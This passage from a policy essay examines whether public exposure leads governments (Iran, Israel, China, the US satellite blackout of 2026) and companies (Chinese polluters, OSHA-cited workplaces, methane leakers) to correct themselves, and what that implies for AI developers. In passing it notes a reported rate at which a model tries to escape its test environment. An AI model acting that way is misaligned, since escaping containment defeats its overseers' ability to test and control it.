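Iran finished the plant anyway and was enriching uranium there by January 2012. It stopped in January 2016, when an agreement that lifted many of the sanctions on Iran took effect, and started again in November 2019, after the United States had left the agreement. The pause came more than six years after the exposure, and the sanctions relief was a large part of the reason for it.

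Fordow was harder to find than Natanz, but that doesn't prove Iran built it because of the exposure of Natanz. A mountain also protects a plant from bombs, and Iran had reason to fear an attack on any site whose location was known.

### Israel and China carry on

In October 1986 the Sunday Times published an account and photographs from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear reactor. Experts concluded from them that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The government kept its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it had nuclear weapons, and it kept the reactor running.

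Israel had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no right to inspect Dimona. The United States supplied Israel with arms and billions of dollars in aid, and could have threatened to withhold them. But the two governments had reached an understanding in 1969 that Israel would keep quiet about its weapons and Washington would not press the matter. Vanunu's evidence added greatly to what the public knew, but it gave the American government little reason to change a policy it had chosen. The episode was most likely to change the behaviour of other Israelis with secrets, who had seen what happened to him.

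China's silo fields are the clearest test of open-source monitoring among these cases. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found the field near Yumen in Planet Labs satellite images. Within two months, other analysts, including one from the Federation of American Scientists, had reported two more fields. Chinese officials did not confirm the discovery, and some Chinese commentators suggested that the structures were wind turbines. The Pentagon later estimated that China had probably completed the three fields in 2022, with at least 300 silos in total.

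No treaty limited China's missiles, so inspectors had no mandate to visit and other states had no agreed penalty to impose. The American military cared most about the discovery, and US Strategic Command welcomed it as support for its own warnings about China. That response favoured more American weapons, which gave China little reason to stop building.

China may not have minded much that its missile silos were exposed. Missiles deter an attack only if the enemy knows about them, and the builders had covered the silos with large domes that were easy to see from above. If the government expected the world to notice, the fact that it kept building shows little about how it responds when someone reveals something it badly wants to hide.

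### Who stood behind the exposure

None of the four governments in the table changed course unless someone able to inspect it, impose sanctions on it or withdraw protection from it acted on the revelation. Taiwan also fits this pattern. In 1988 the United States, which protected the island and had a defecting scientist's account of its secret weapons work, made it shut down the reactor involved.

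The evidence for this pattern is limited. Iran was already under inspection and sanctions when its Fordow enrichment plant was revealed, and it still completed the plant. Powerful states, like activists choosing a company, may also press hardest on the targets they expect to yield, which would make pressure look more effective than it is. And with only six episodes in four countries, we cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of a war in a neighbouring country or a change of government.

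If AI developers are like these governments, they will correct themselves when a regulator or a major customer pursues what was exposed, but seldom after publication alone. This prediction can be tested against the record of companies. If they often correct themselves after publication alone, companies do differ from states.

Human rights research offers broader evidence of how governments respond to bad publicity. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to see what happened after the United Nations, Amnesty International or the news media publicised a government's abuses. Governments often improved political rights afterwards, such as by changing how they ran elections, but they rarely reduced killings, torture and other political terror, which sometimes increased. She suggests that some leaders could not control the police and soldiers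 who committed the abuses, while others made a visible reform and used terror to counteract it. The second explanation resembles Iran's conduct, in that the government makes concessions it can tolerate while protecting what it values. But the finding applies poorly to weapons programmes. Torture may involve thousands of officers acting on local orders, whereas a government can close an enrichment plant with a single decision. Publicity about abuses also does not show a rival army what to attack. And since critics choose which governments to name, some of the later abuse may reflect crises that were already getting worse.

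### What the record leaves out

A list of exposed programmes leaves out those that stayed secret. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme through the 1970s and 1980s, and Western governments understood its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Missile silos and uranium enrichment halls are easier to expose because they are large and stay in one place.

Some programmes are missing from the record because private pressure worked. A government that finds a rival's secret site can publish the evidence or use it privately, as the United States tried to do with India. If the rival backs down at once, the public may never hear of the site, and historians will not count it as an exposure. The cases they do count are then the disputes that quiet diplomacy failed to settle. But the governments that hide their programmes most successfully may also be the most determined,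 and exposing them might have achieved even less than exposing Iran did. It is therefore unclear which way the missing programmes bias the record.

Programmes that never started leave even less evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments consider building a secret weapon. Sixty drop the idea because they expect to be caught, and forty go ahead. Outsiders expose ten of the forty, and two of those ten stop. A historian who studies the ten will conclude that exposure stops one programme in five, although exposure or the fear of it stopped 62 of the 100 governments.

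This second bias makes exposure look weaker than it is, but nobody knows by how much. A government that never built a bomb may have feared discovery, or it may have lacked the money or felt safe without one. Cabinet papers occasionally reveal the reason, usually decades later. It would also be wrong to assume that many governments were deterred just because such cases can't be seen.

The record of companies has the same gaps, and they may well be larger. A company can drop a plan that was only ever proposed in a meeting, and outsiders are even less likely to learn about it than about an abandoned reactor.

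### When the audience is at home

In the nuclear cases, the audiences with leverage were mostly foreign. A democracy must also answer to its own voters, and commercial satellites have changed what those voters can find out. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) examines how this affects public support for leaders and their foreign policies. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos argue that private owners of satellite images can now publish information whose release governments used to control, and that outsiders can use that information to check official claims.

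They tested the argument with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. They found that commercial satellite images could shift opinion. This suggests that ordinary people notice such evidence, which is one step in how exposure could constrain a government. But an answer given minutes after reading about an image may not predict a vote months later, when the respondent has also heard the government's reply and has other worries. Public opinion also matters less where voters cannot remove the government, so the result applies more to the United States than to China or Iran.

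### Closing the window

The United States faced this kind of scrutiny in 2026, when it went to war with Iran alongside Israel. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes how news organisations used commercial satellite images, many from Planet Labs, to report damage to American bases across the Gulf in the first days of the war. They also showed that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an elementary school that killed 175 people, which the Pentagon initially disputed.

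Planet, whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, imposed the first limits itself. On 6 March it announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On 11 March it extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. It said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to stop adversaries using the images to attack allied forces and civilians. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding images dating back to about 9 March, though it would still release some case by case. This time it cited a US government request that all satellite image providers voluntarily do the same.

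American law already allows the government to order such a blackout. Since 1992 every US commercial satellite operator has needed a licence, which includes "shutter control", a power to make the company withhold images for national security. According to CJR the government has never formally used it. Under a 2020 rule change, a formal order would have had to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. A request has no such limit, and satellite companies find it hard to refuse. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), relaying the New York Times, describes the US government as their main customer. Vantor, another large American provider, said it had received no explicit request and was following its own policies, but it also restricted its images.

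Officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to target American troops. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources, including Chinese ones. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought that the two-week delay had already solved the targeting problem, and guessed that embarrassment explained the restrictions beyond it. His argument is strong for troops and ships, which move, but weaker for buildings, because an enemy could use a month-old picture to see which of its strikes had missed. The government's motive remains uncertain, but the restriction could protect it from scrutiny even if it did not intend a cover-up.

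Journalists got around part of the blackout. Washington Post reporters checked satellite images released by Iran against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. With recent Planet images, they could have worked faster and been more certain. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing over what happened.

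By early July Planet had restored its pictures of Iran. Israel National News reported that about 250,000 images were available, revealing destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. The limits stayed in place for most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). So the public could again inspect the damage to America's enemy, but images of much of the region where America and its allies operated remained restricted. In November Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarised a New York Times report that the restrictions had spread to places where no American forces were officially stationed. A House of Representatives committee had meanwhile asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to plan tighter regulation of satellite companies with government contracts.

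European public satellites did not fully make up for the loss. The investigative group Bellingcat compared when the European Union's Copernicus satellites took pictures with when those pictures appeared online. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that Bellingcat found extra delays of about 24 hours since 28 March for Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank. A week after Bellingcat published its findings, the European Commission confirmed that it was restricting some images, but it continued to do so and would not say where or for how long.

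A one-day delay in releasing satellite images hardly matters to analysts counting silos, which take months to build, but an indefinite hold matters a great deal. Such a hold is easier to impose when most analysts depend on a few companies in one country. Washington can't block access completely, because Chinese companies can photograph the same places and sell the pictures. But those companies answer to their own government and are very unlikely to publish images of the silos at Yumen.

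## Experiments and natural experiments on exposed companies

The governments whose weapons programmes were exposed seldom changed course unless somebody with power over them acted, but we can't tell from six episodes what the publicity itself contributed. Ordinary companies are easier to study because there are thousands of them, they break the same rules repeatedly, and researchers can expose some at random and not others. In both the nuclear cases and the famous boycotts, critics may have picked targets that were likely to yield anyway, and choosing companies at random removes that problem.

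The best evidence comes from an experiment on Chinese factories and a natural experiment on American workplaces. In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident, rather than a researcher, sorts similar companies into exposed and unexposed groups.

### Complaints about emissions that anyone could look up

China's largest industrial polluters must run automatic sensors where they discharge waste. Since 2013 local environmental agencies have had to publish the hourly readings online beside each plant's legal limits. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, used this system for a nationwide experiment on 24,620 plants, which produce more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions.

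In 2019 more than 33% of these plants broke a limit, although regulators, neighbours and journalists could all see the readings. The violations were visible and each was linked to a named plant, so the first two links in the chain from publication to constraint were in place, but visibility alone had not prevented the violations.

Buntaine and colleagues visited regulators and joined a handful of inspections to find out why. Local politicians wanted growth and jobs, and they often told regulators unofficially to go easy on important firms. The law left room for this, because an agency had to confirm the violation on site, issue a warning, wait a month and inspect again before it could impose a large fine or a shutdown. Almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed to comply, but sometimes switched it off because it used a lot of energy. Regulators did have one strong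 reason to act, because a protest over pollution could end their careers.

The experiment ran from May to December 2020, with plants randomly assigned to groups. Each day the researchers checked the previous day's readings, and graduate students who did not know which group a plant belonged to removed false alarms, such as spikes after production had stopped. The researchers took no action on a seventh of the plants. Volunteers complained privately about five-sevenths, through a direct message to the regulator, a government website, a hotline or a telephone call to the company. For the remaining seventh, volunteers posted the complaint on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. All the complaints had the same core content, so the public and private ones differed mainly in who could see them.

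| Group | Plants breaking a limit on an average day | Sulphur dioxide concentration | Water pollution (chemical oxygen demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 0.94% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Private complaint | About 0.71% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Public complaint | About 0.36% | 12.2% lower | 3.7% lower |

Private complaints cut violations by about a quarter and public ones by more than 60%. The result for water pollution is statistically weaker than the others. These figures are averages over every plant in a group, including the many that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint. Most of the fall in violations came from plants that had broken the rules in the weeks before the experiment.

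Many of the plants that improved cut their pollution to below 40% of the limit, as one would expect if managers had simply switched on equipment they already owned. In the decision model, V, the value of continuing to pollute, was little more than the energy cost saved by leaving that equipment off.

A plant could also have improved its readings by tampering with the sensors. Buntaine and colleagues looked for missing hours and suspiciously low values and found no increase in either. They also compared cities where they had put 95% of the plants into a complaint group with cities where they had put in only 70%. Government air-quality stations, which the plants could not tamper with, recorded about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the 95% cities, though that estimate is noisy. The same comparison showed no sign that inspectors had neglected other plants to pursue the ones that drew complaints.

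### Why ten likes mattered

The researchers then varied how popular the public complaints appeared to be. They hired a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have averaged fewer than one. Regulators became about 40% more likely to reply, and their replies doubled in length. The probability of an on-site investigation rose by nearly 65%.

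That last figure is measured from a low base, since regulators had answered only about 7% of the ordinary posts with proof of an investigation. Most of the promoted posts still produced no documented visit. An official who feels watched may also be quicker to post proof of a visit that would have happened anyway. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because plants whose first violation drew a promoted post were less likely to offend again than plants whose first violation drew an ordinary one.

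Buntaine and colleagues found little evidence that the companies were protecting their own image. Plants that made finished goods, whose owners might worry more about a brand, improved no more consistently than plants that sold to other manufacturers. Private phone calls to companies and private complaints to their regulators had similarly modest effects. Publicity also did not work by prompting more complaints from other citizens.

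The regulators' careers seem to have mattered more. Officials in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion was closer, responded more strongly to public complaints than officials who had just started. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that the complaints appeared to shift regulators' attention from economic growth to preventing unrest.

This complicates the comparison between companies and states. The factories cut their pollution, but government offices in an authoritarian state responded most clearly to the publicity. China's local officials sent inspectors to factories because of posts on Weibo, yet China kept building missile silos after foreign analysts published pictures of them. Pollution was a routine matter for the officials, and they feared that residents might protest, whereas protests about the silos were unlikely. Whether the exposed party is a government may therefore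 be a weaker guide to its response than what it would have to give up and who is angry.

### How a press release changed the neighbours

The American evidence concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. In 2009, OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about workplaces whose fines reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examines whether other employers became safer after reading about a neighbour.

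OSHA deliberately publicised the worst offenders, so he could not fairly compare publicised workplaces with the rest. The threshold allowed a fairer comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose OSHA fines one factory $39,000 and another $41,000. The two factories are probably about equally dangerous, and the difference in fines may depend on which inspector came or which standards that inspector happened to check. But only the second fine is large enough for a press release. If later inspections find fewer violations near factories just above the threshold than near factories just below it, the publicity is the most likely reason.

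The design would fail if employers could bargain their fines down to just below the threshold. In a working paper, Johnson (2017) explains that OSHA had told only its own staff about the rule. He found no cluster of fines just below the threshold, and workplaces on either side of it had similar records.

OSHA followed its rule loosely, so he needed one more step. According to figures in the *Online Appendix* to the published paper, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Since crossing the line produced, on average, only about a quarter of a press release, the effect of a whole one is

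0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

The average was 2.3 violations, so a press release cut violations at neighbouring workplaces by about 73%. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from under 20% to over 100% of the average.

Other checks support the finding that publicity had some effect. Before 2009, two OSHA regions already used the $40,000 threshold, and Johnson found the drop in violations in those regions but not in the others. The effect also shrank with distance, from 1.7 fewer violations within 5 km to 0.8 within 10 km and 0.7 within 50 km. Workplaces in other sectors, whose managers would not have read the same trade publications, did not improve.

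Johnson's best-known figure is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His working paper had estimated "at least 40", but it counted only workplaces within 5 km, and the effect reaches much further. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) estimated that similar workplaces within 50 km improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. Press releases couldn't replace inspections, however, because every release reported what an inspector had found and what the employer had to pay.

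Almost all of this is evidence of deterrence, which is hardly visible in the record of secret weapons programmes. Johnson could measure it because OSHA kept inspecting neighbouring workplaces for its own reasons.

His evidence about the exposed workplaces themselves is weaker. Later inspections found fewer violations at workplaces just above the threshold than at those just below it. But when he left out inspections triggered by a complaint, referral or accident, the difference shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance. Exposure may well lead to correction too, but the sample was too small to establish that.

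### Workers with something to bargain with

To find out whom employers feared, Johnson then compared counties by the strength of their trade unions, measured as the share of inspected workplaces that had a union. In strongly unionised counties, a press release led to 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at similar workplaces within 10 km, but in weakly unionised counties the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. He found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting employees avoid paying union fees.

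His explanation is that a press release gives workers an argument, but they need bargaining power to use it. A strong union can demand a guardrail or higher pay for dangerous work, while workers without one may read the same article and be able to do little. Nearby employers could expect the same treatment if the newspaper reported their own violations.

The estimates are imprecise, so a moderate effect in weakly unionised counties remains possible. Strongly unionised places also differ from others in their politics and industries, and those differences might contribute. Newspapers played a part. Small local papers were more likely than large ones to cover a press release, and the effect was more than twice as large in areas where a small paper dominated.

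Employers may also have feared OSHA itself. Violations of rules that a press release didn't mention fell by as much as violations of those it did, which is evidence against the idea that employers were just learning which rules the agency was enforcing. But a manager who reads about a neighbour's fine may start to worry about inspections in general. A union can also call in an inspector, which makes it hard to separate fear of workers from fear of the regulator.

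Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught, reported two anecdotes that fit his account. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised widespread violations there. A former head of OSHA also recalled company lawyers telling him that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine. The second story is hearsay from someone with a reason to like the policy, but it is easy to believe because so many of the fines were small.

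### Which misconduct costs a company its reputation

Neither study measured how much the exposed companies stood to lose. Financial economists estimate this by measuring how far a company's market value falls when news of misconduct breaks, beyond what the wider market would explain. They then subtract fines, damages and the cost of fixing the problem. They call the rest the reputational loss, meaning the future business that investors expect the company to lose because people trust it less.

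If a company pays a $10 million fine and its market value falls by $100 million, investors expect it to lose another $90 million in other ways. If its value falls by only $10 million, they expect no further losses.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, applied the method to companies penalised by Britain's financial regulators. These regulators made a single announcement in each case, with full details of the penalty. In other countries the news often leaks out over months, which makes the total loss hard to measure. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, but they followed only misconduct that had harmed customers or investors, with no measurable loss when a company had harmed third parties.

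In an earlier version of the paper, Armour and colleagues reported that fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices. Investors may have expected a larger fine, or they may have learned that the company was profiting from harm to others and had received only a fairly small fine for it. Armour and colleagues argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, since investors add no penalty of their own.

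Research on polluters supports the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, leaving no significant reputational loss. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 but could document fines for only 148, so the comparison covers a minority of the cases. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They also examined more recent violations, for which share prices fell by less and the reputational loss was again insignificant. This evidence suggests that public concern about the environment had not made investors expect customers to leave.

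Companies that deceive their own investors lose far more when caught. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. The reputational loss was also more than 2.5 times the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the companies' value, so investors did more than correct for the inflated price.

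Share prices reflect what investors expect, and a company might change its conduct without its shares falling, or its shares might fall without its conduct changing. But the pattern is consistent enough to be useful. In the decision model, customers and investors add a large expected loss when they are the victims but very little when strangers are. An AI developer that misled investors about its finances could expect the market to punish it severely. After a breach like the one in Australia, punishment would have to come mainly from the law, unless the incident made customers fear for their own files, which is possible when the same agents work for them.

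Boycott organizers try to get customers to punish companies for harming other people. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Only a minority of the companies conceded. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. A boycott of an AI developer with fast-growing revenue would lack the advantage of declining sales, but it would be very likely to attract a lot of press coverage. A boycott of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could therefore put more pressure on the company through press coverage than through cancelled subscriptions.

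### How far the results carry over to AI developers

The factories and workplaces had broken specific rules. When a sensor read above the limit, a volunteer could name the plant, the pollutant and the violation in a short post, and the regulator knew what to do about it. Much of what outsiders learn about AI developers has no limit to compare it with, and publicity that works through regulators can do little until they have a rule to enforce. For example, no law limits how often a model may try to escape its test environment, so someone complaining publicly about the rate that Anthropic reported could not have cited a rule.

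Reporting deadlines such as California's are an exception, because anyone who knows when an incident happened and when the company reported it can tell whether the report was late. If the Chinese results apply anywhere in AI, they should apply to late reports, because the rule is clear and easy to follow.

The companies in these experiments also had to give up little to comply. A factory manager had to switch on a machine, and a building contractor had to put up a guardrail. V is much higher for a developer with a close rival, so the same publicity is less likely to outweigh it. The experiments therefore support the modest prediction that exposure will get developers to report sooner or run a test they had promised far more readily than it will get them to abandon a training run.

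Most of the exposed companies were also small compared with the authority that monitored them. Only about 1% of OSHA's inspections reached its $40,000 threshold, yet that sum would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found no significant relation between a polluter's size and the legal penalties it paid, which means that the largest companies paid the least in proportion to their size. If harming third parties causes little reputational loss beyond the fine, and the fine is trivial, a very large company has little to fear from either.

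Size and political protection may matter less than this suggests. In China, public complaints reduced violations at state-owned plants at least as much as at private ones, although the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. This happened even though one might expect a local regulator to leave state-owned plants alone. A regulator under enough public pressure may act against a company that its own government wants to succeed. It is less clear that a national government would act against its leading AI developer, because officials may consider that developer more important to their country than any single factory was to China.

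The finding about workers looks more favourable. Unions mattered in Johnson's study because they gave employees bargaining power. AI researchers mostly lack unions, but scarce researchers whom competitors want to hire have plenty of bargaining power individually. They have less personal stake in safety, though. The workers near a publicised factory were demanding protection for themselves, whereas an AI researcher who objects to an unsafe model is mostly acting for strangers, and may own shares that will be worth less if the company slows down. Johnson's results show what workers with bargaining power can do about a danger to themselves, but not how many would use that power to protect other people.

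The surprise in Johnson's study would also be hard to repeat with AI developers. OSHA never announced its policy, so nearby employers first learned of the threat from its press releases. AI developers have known for years that reporters are looking for their failures, so one more article changes their expectations less than the first article about a local poultry plant changed those of nearby employers. Part of the deterrent effect may already have happened without anyone measuring it.

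Finally, both studies relied on sources that few people could dispute. The Chinese readings came from sensors that outside contractors had installed under video surveillance, and the American violations came from inspectors who had walked through the building. Outsiders who study AI developers usually rely on leaks, inferences from photographs or the company's own account, and a developer can plausibly deny the first two.

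No experiment has tested public exposure on governments the way these studies tested it on companies. Satellite methane alerts come closer to a direct comparison because they go to both companies and governments. A regulator could run a version of the Chinese experiment on AI developers, for example by choosing at random which late incident reports to publicise. But Buntaine and colleagues had 24,620 plants to work with. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and each closely watches what happens to the others, so such an experiment could take many years to produce a clear answer.

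## Companies and governments watched by the same satellites

Methane leaks allow a nearly direct comparison between companies and governments, because one United Nations system alerts both to them. Methane is the main ingredient of natural gas, and it escapes from wells, pipelines and faulty flares, the flames that burn off unwanted gas. Over twenty years it warms the planet about 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Plugging a leak also leaves the operator with more gas to sell, which is a reason to fix it quickly.

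The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Methane Alert and Response System, or MARS, in 2022. It ran a pilot in 2023 and has operated the full system since 2024. The alerts covered only oil and gas sites at first, and UNEP began extending them to coal mines and landfills in 2026.

### From a plume to an alert

Satellite instruments detect methane by measuring sunlight reflected off the ground, which is weaker at the wavelengths the gas absorbs. Bloomberg's *These Companies Are Pushing Back on Science Showing Their Pollution* explains that clouds interfere with many observations and that soil rich in carbonates can look like methane. MARS combines data from more than 30 satellite instruments. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI models flag possible plumes, and analysts check each one before UNEP sends an alert.

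The analysts attribute a plume by tracing it back to a point on the ground and matching that point to a site. UNEP then notifies the government and, where it can, the operator. In *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System* (2026), Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, most of whom work on the system at UNEP, put the delay between observation and alert at no more than 15 days.

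The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has worked out with UNEP how a government should respond to a satellite methane alert. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* describes five steps. An official classifies the alert and passes it to the likely operator. The operator finds the source and repairs it or plans a repair, the official checks the operator's account, and the government reports back to UNEP. Under a non-binding timetable, the five steps should take 30 days for the largest and most persistent leaks and 90 days for the least urgent.

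UNEP counts a response when someone has investigated the alert and sent information back. An operator that reports releasing the gas on purpose, under a permit, has therefore responded without repairing anything, while one that stops a leak by tightening a valve but tells nobody has not responded. Journalists sometimes confuse responses with repairs. WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) described UNEP's target for 2030 as fixing 80% of major leaks, but the target is an 80% response rate. In comparing companies with states, only a verified repair counts as correction.

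### Many alerts, few replies

In November 2024, UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024) reported 15 responses to 1,200 alerts, a response rate of about 1%. A year later the rate had risen to 12%, and in June 2026 UNEP (2026) put it at 13%.

| Date | Alerts since launch | Response rate | Verified repairs or other fixes since launch | Countries with a response rate of at least 80% |
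|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,200 | About 1% | No total given | Not given |
| October 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25 in 10 countries | Not given |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | Over 40 in 10 countries | 10 |
| November 2026 | Not given | Not given | 46 in 13 countries | 13 |

The jump from 1% to 12% probably overstates the improvement, because UNEP seems to have changed what it counts. UNEP calculated the 2024 figure by dividing responses by alerts. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) describes a newer method that takes the previous twelve months and divides the number of sources that drew a response by the number that drew an alert. If one leaking well set off ten alerts and its operator explained the problem once, the old method could give a response rate of 10% for that well, while the new one would give 100%. The newer rates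 also cover only a year, so they can't be multiplied by the number of alerts since launch.

Even so, replies became more common. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues counted more than 1,500 oil and gas sources that had been the subject of alerts since the alerts began. More than 170 of them (about 11%) had drawn feedback, and nearly 25 (fewer than 2%) had been effectively fixed.

They give reasons not to read the second figure as defiance. Most of the plumes that governments and companies explained came from short, permitted events, such as planned maintenance or emergency releases, that had ended by themselves. Some operators had made temporary repairs that UNEP did not count, and others needed months or years to rebuild equipment. This is a reasonable defence of those that replied, but it doesn't cover the nearly 90% of sources about which UNEP heard nothing. An operator with a good excuse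 also has more reason to reply than one without.

The repairs cut emissions by more than their number suggests, because a few very large leaks release a great deal of gas. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) equates the emissions from all 46 sources with those of 26 million cars over a year. But the global total has not started to fall, according to IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*.

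### No separate score for companies

Separate response rates for private companies, state-owned companies and governments would settle the matter, but UNEP's headline figures do not provide them. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2024* (2024) gives a single rate for "governments and companies", and the later breakdown is by country.

It would be difficult to split the response rate between companies and governments, since most replies need both. UNEP hears nothing, and the country's rate falls, if an operator sends its regulator a full account that the regulator doesn't forward, or if the regulator passes on the alert and the operator ignores it. State-owned companies complicate this further, because the government that ought to press them may also depend on their revenue.

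The breakdown by country shows that administration matters a great deal. Down To Earth's *Methane leaks wasting gas equal to twice losses from Strait of Hormuz* reports that UNEP received responses about nearly a third of sources in countries with an official contact point for the alerts, and about 2% elsewhere. If those rates and the global 12% response rate count the same sources, only about a third of the sources were in countries with a contact point. Alerts about the rest may never have reached anyone whose job was to handle them. But governments that appoint a contact were probably already more willing to act, so appointing one everywhere would not necessarily raise the global rate to a third.

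Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya reached the 80% mark between June and November 2026. State-owned companies dominate the oil industry in three of the four, which counts against a simple rule that private operators respond and states don't. A country with few leaks can reach the mark more easily, since one that receives alerts about two sources and explains both scores 100%. Ten countries had reached the mark by June and four more by November, but UNEP counted thirteen in November rather than fourteen, so one of the earlier ten may have dropped below it.

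*Improving the Control of Methane Emissions Using Satellite Data* (Parson, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) lists obstacles that can stop an official or operator from acting on such data, namely a lack of access to it, understanding, trust, capacity, legal authority or motivation. Only a lack of motivation reflects how sensitive they are to exposure. Any of these obstacles can contribute to a low response rate, and a large company in a rich country is likely to face fewer of the other five than a small ministry in a poor one.

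### A repair in Algeria and a denial in Mexico

In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that UNEP says had lasted decades. Stopping it had the same near-term effect as taking half a million cars off the road each year. UNEP credits both the government and the oil and gas industry. In Nigeria, a six-month leak ended within two weeks when the operator replaced faulty equipment. Inger Andersen, UNEP's director, said some repairs required only tightening bolts.

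In the decision model, V, the value of continuing, is close to zero for leaks like these and may be negative once the operator can sell the saved gas, so they should be among the easiest problems for exposure to correct. But the successes are weak evidence of pressure, because an operator with so little reason to let a leak continue may fix it simply because the alert revealed it. AI developers also learn of some incidents from outsiders who notice what their systems have done before they do, but they already know about the models and training plans they deliberately withhold.

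Spanish scientists published satellite findings about an offshore platform belonging to Pemex, Mexico's state-owned oil company. They estimated that over 17 days in December 2021 the platform released methane equal to about 3% of the annual emissions of Mexico's oil and gas sector, probably because two flares had failed. After one of the scientists reported a second leak in September 2022, Pemex's chief executive, Octavio Romero, posted a video of himself circling the platform in a helicopter and called the information "totally false".

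Pemex relied on a consultancy that one of its regulators had authorised. The consultancy claimed that the scientists had overestimated the methane by 95% and that most of the gas was nitrogen and other harmless gases. The scientists replied that their sensors cannot detect nitrogen. The authorities rejected a freedom-of-information request for the consultancy's study. The scientists clearly had the stronger argument on the physics, and Pemex's refusal to let anyone check its evidence weakens its position further.

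Pemex was the world's most indebted oil company and had reasons not to admit leaks on this scale. Bloomberg reports that admitting them could have raised its borrowing costs, disrupted the president's plan to rescue it and hurt his party in the next election. A private company with heavy debts would also worry about borrowing costs, but only a state-owned one is likely to have all three worries.

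Private companies disputed satellite findings too. Glencore, the Swiss mining group, said that dust, smoke and water vapour could distort measurements of its Hail Creek coal mine in Australia, although the researchers had used 32 clear-sky observations. Buzachi Neft, a gas company in Kazakhstan with British owners, sent a 17-page rebuttal after a well failed in June 2023. It also sent a video of a worker firing a flare into the escaping cloud, intended to show that the cloud held too little methane to catch fire. An American engineering professor pointed out that methane usually ignites only above a concentration of about 5%, so a very large leak could fail to ignite.

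Kazakh regulators had recently ordered another oil venture to pay $5 billion over stored sulphur, which gave Buzachi Neft an obvious reason not to confess. A large penalty makes exposure more costly, but it also makes denial more attractive while the facts are in dispute. Roland Kupers, an adviser to UNEP's methane observatory, concluded that regulators and campaigners must first build trust with polluters, and compared the process to Alcoholics Anonymous. This approach may suit an operator that can afford the repair and fears embarrassment, but it is less useful when the operator would rather not spend the money.

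A fix can still follow a denial. Mexico and Kazakhstan were among the countries with newly confirmed fixes in November 2026, though UNEP's announcement did not name the operators.

### Alerts that the public may not see

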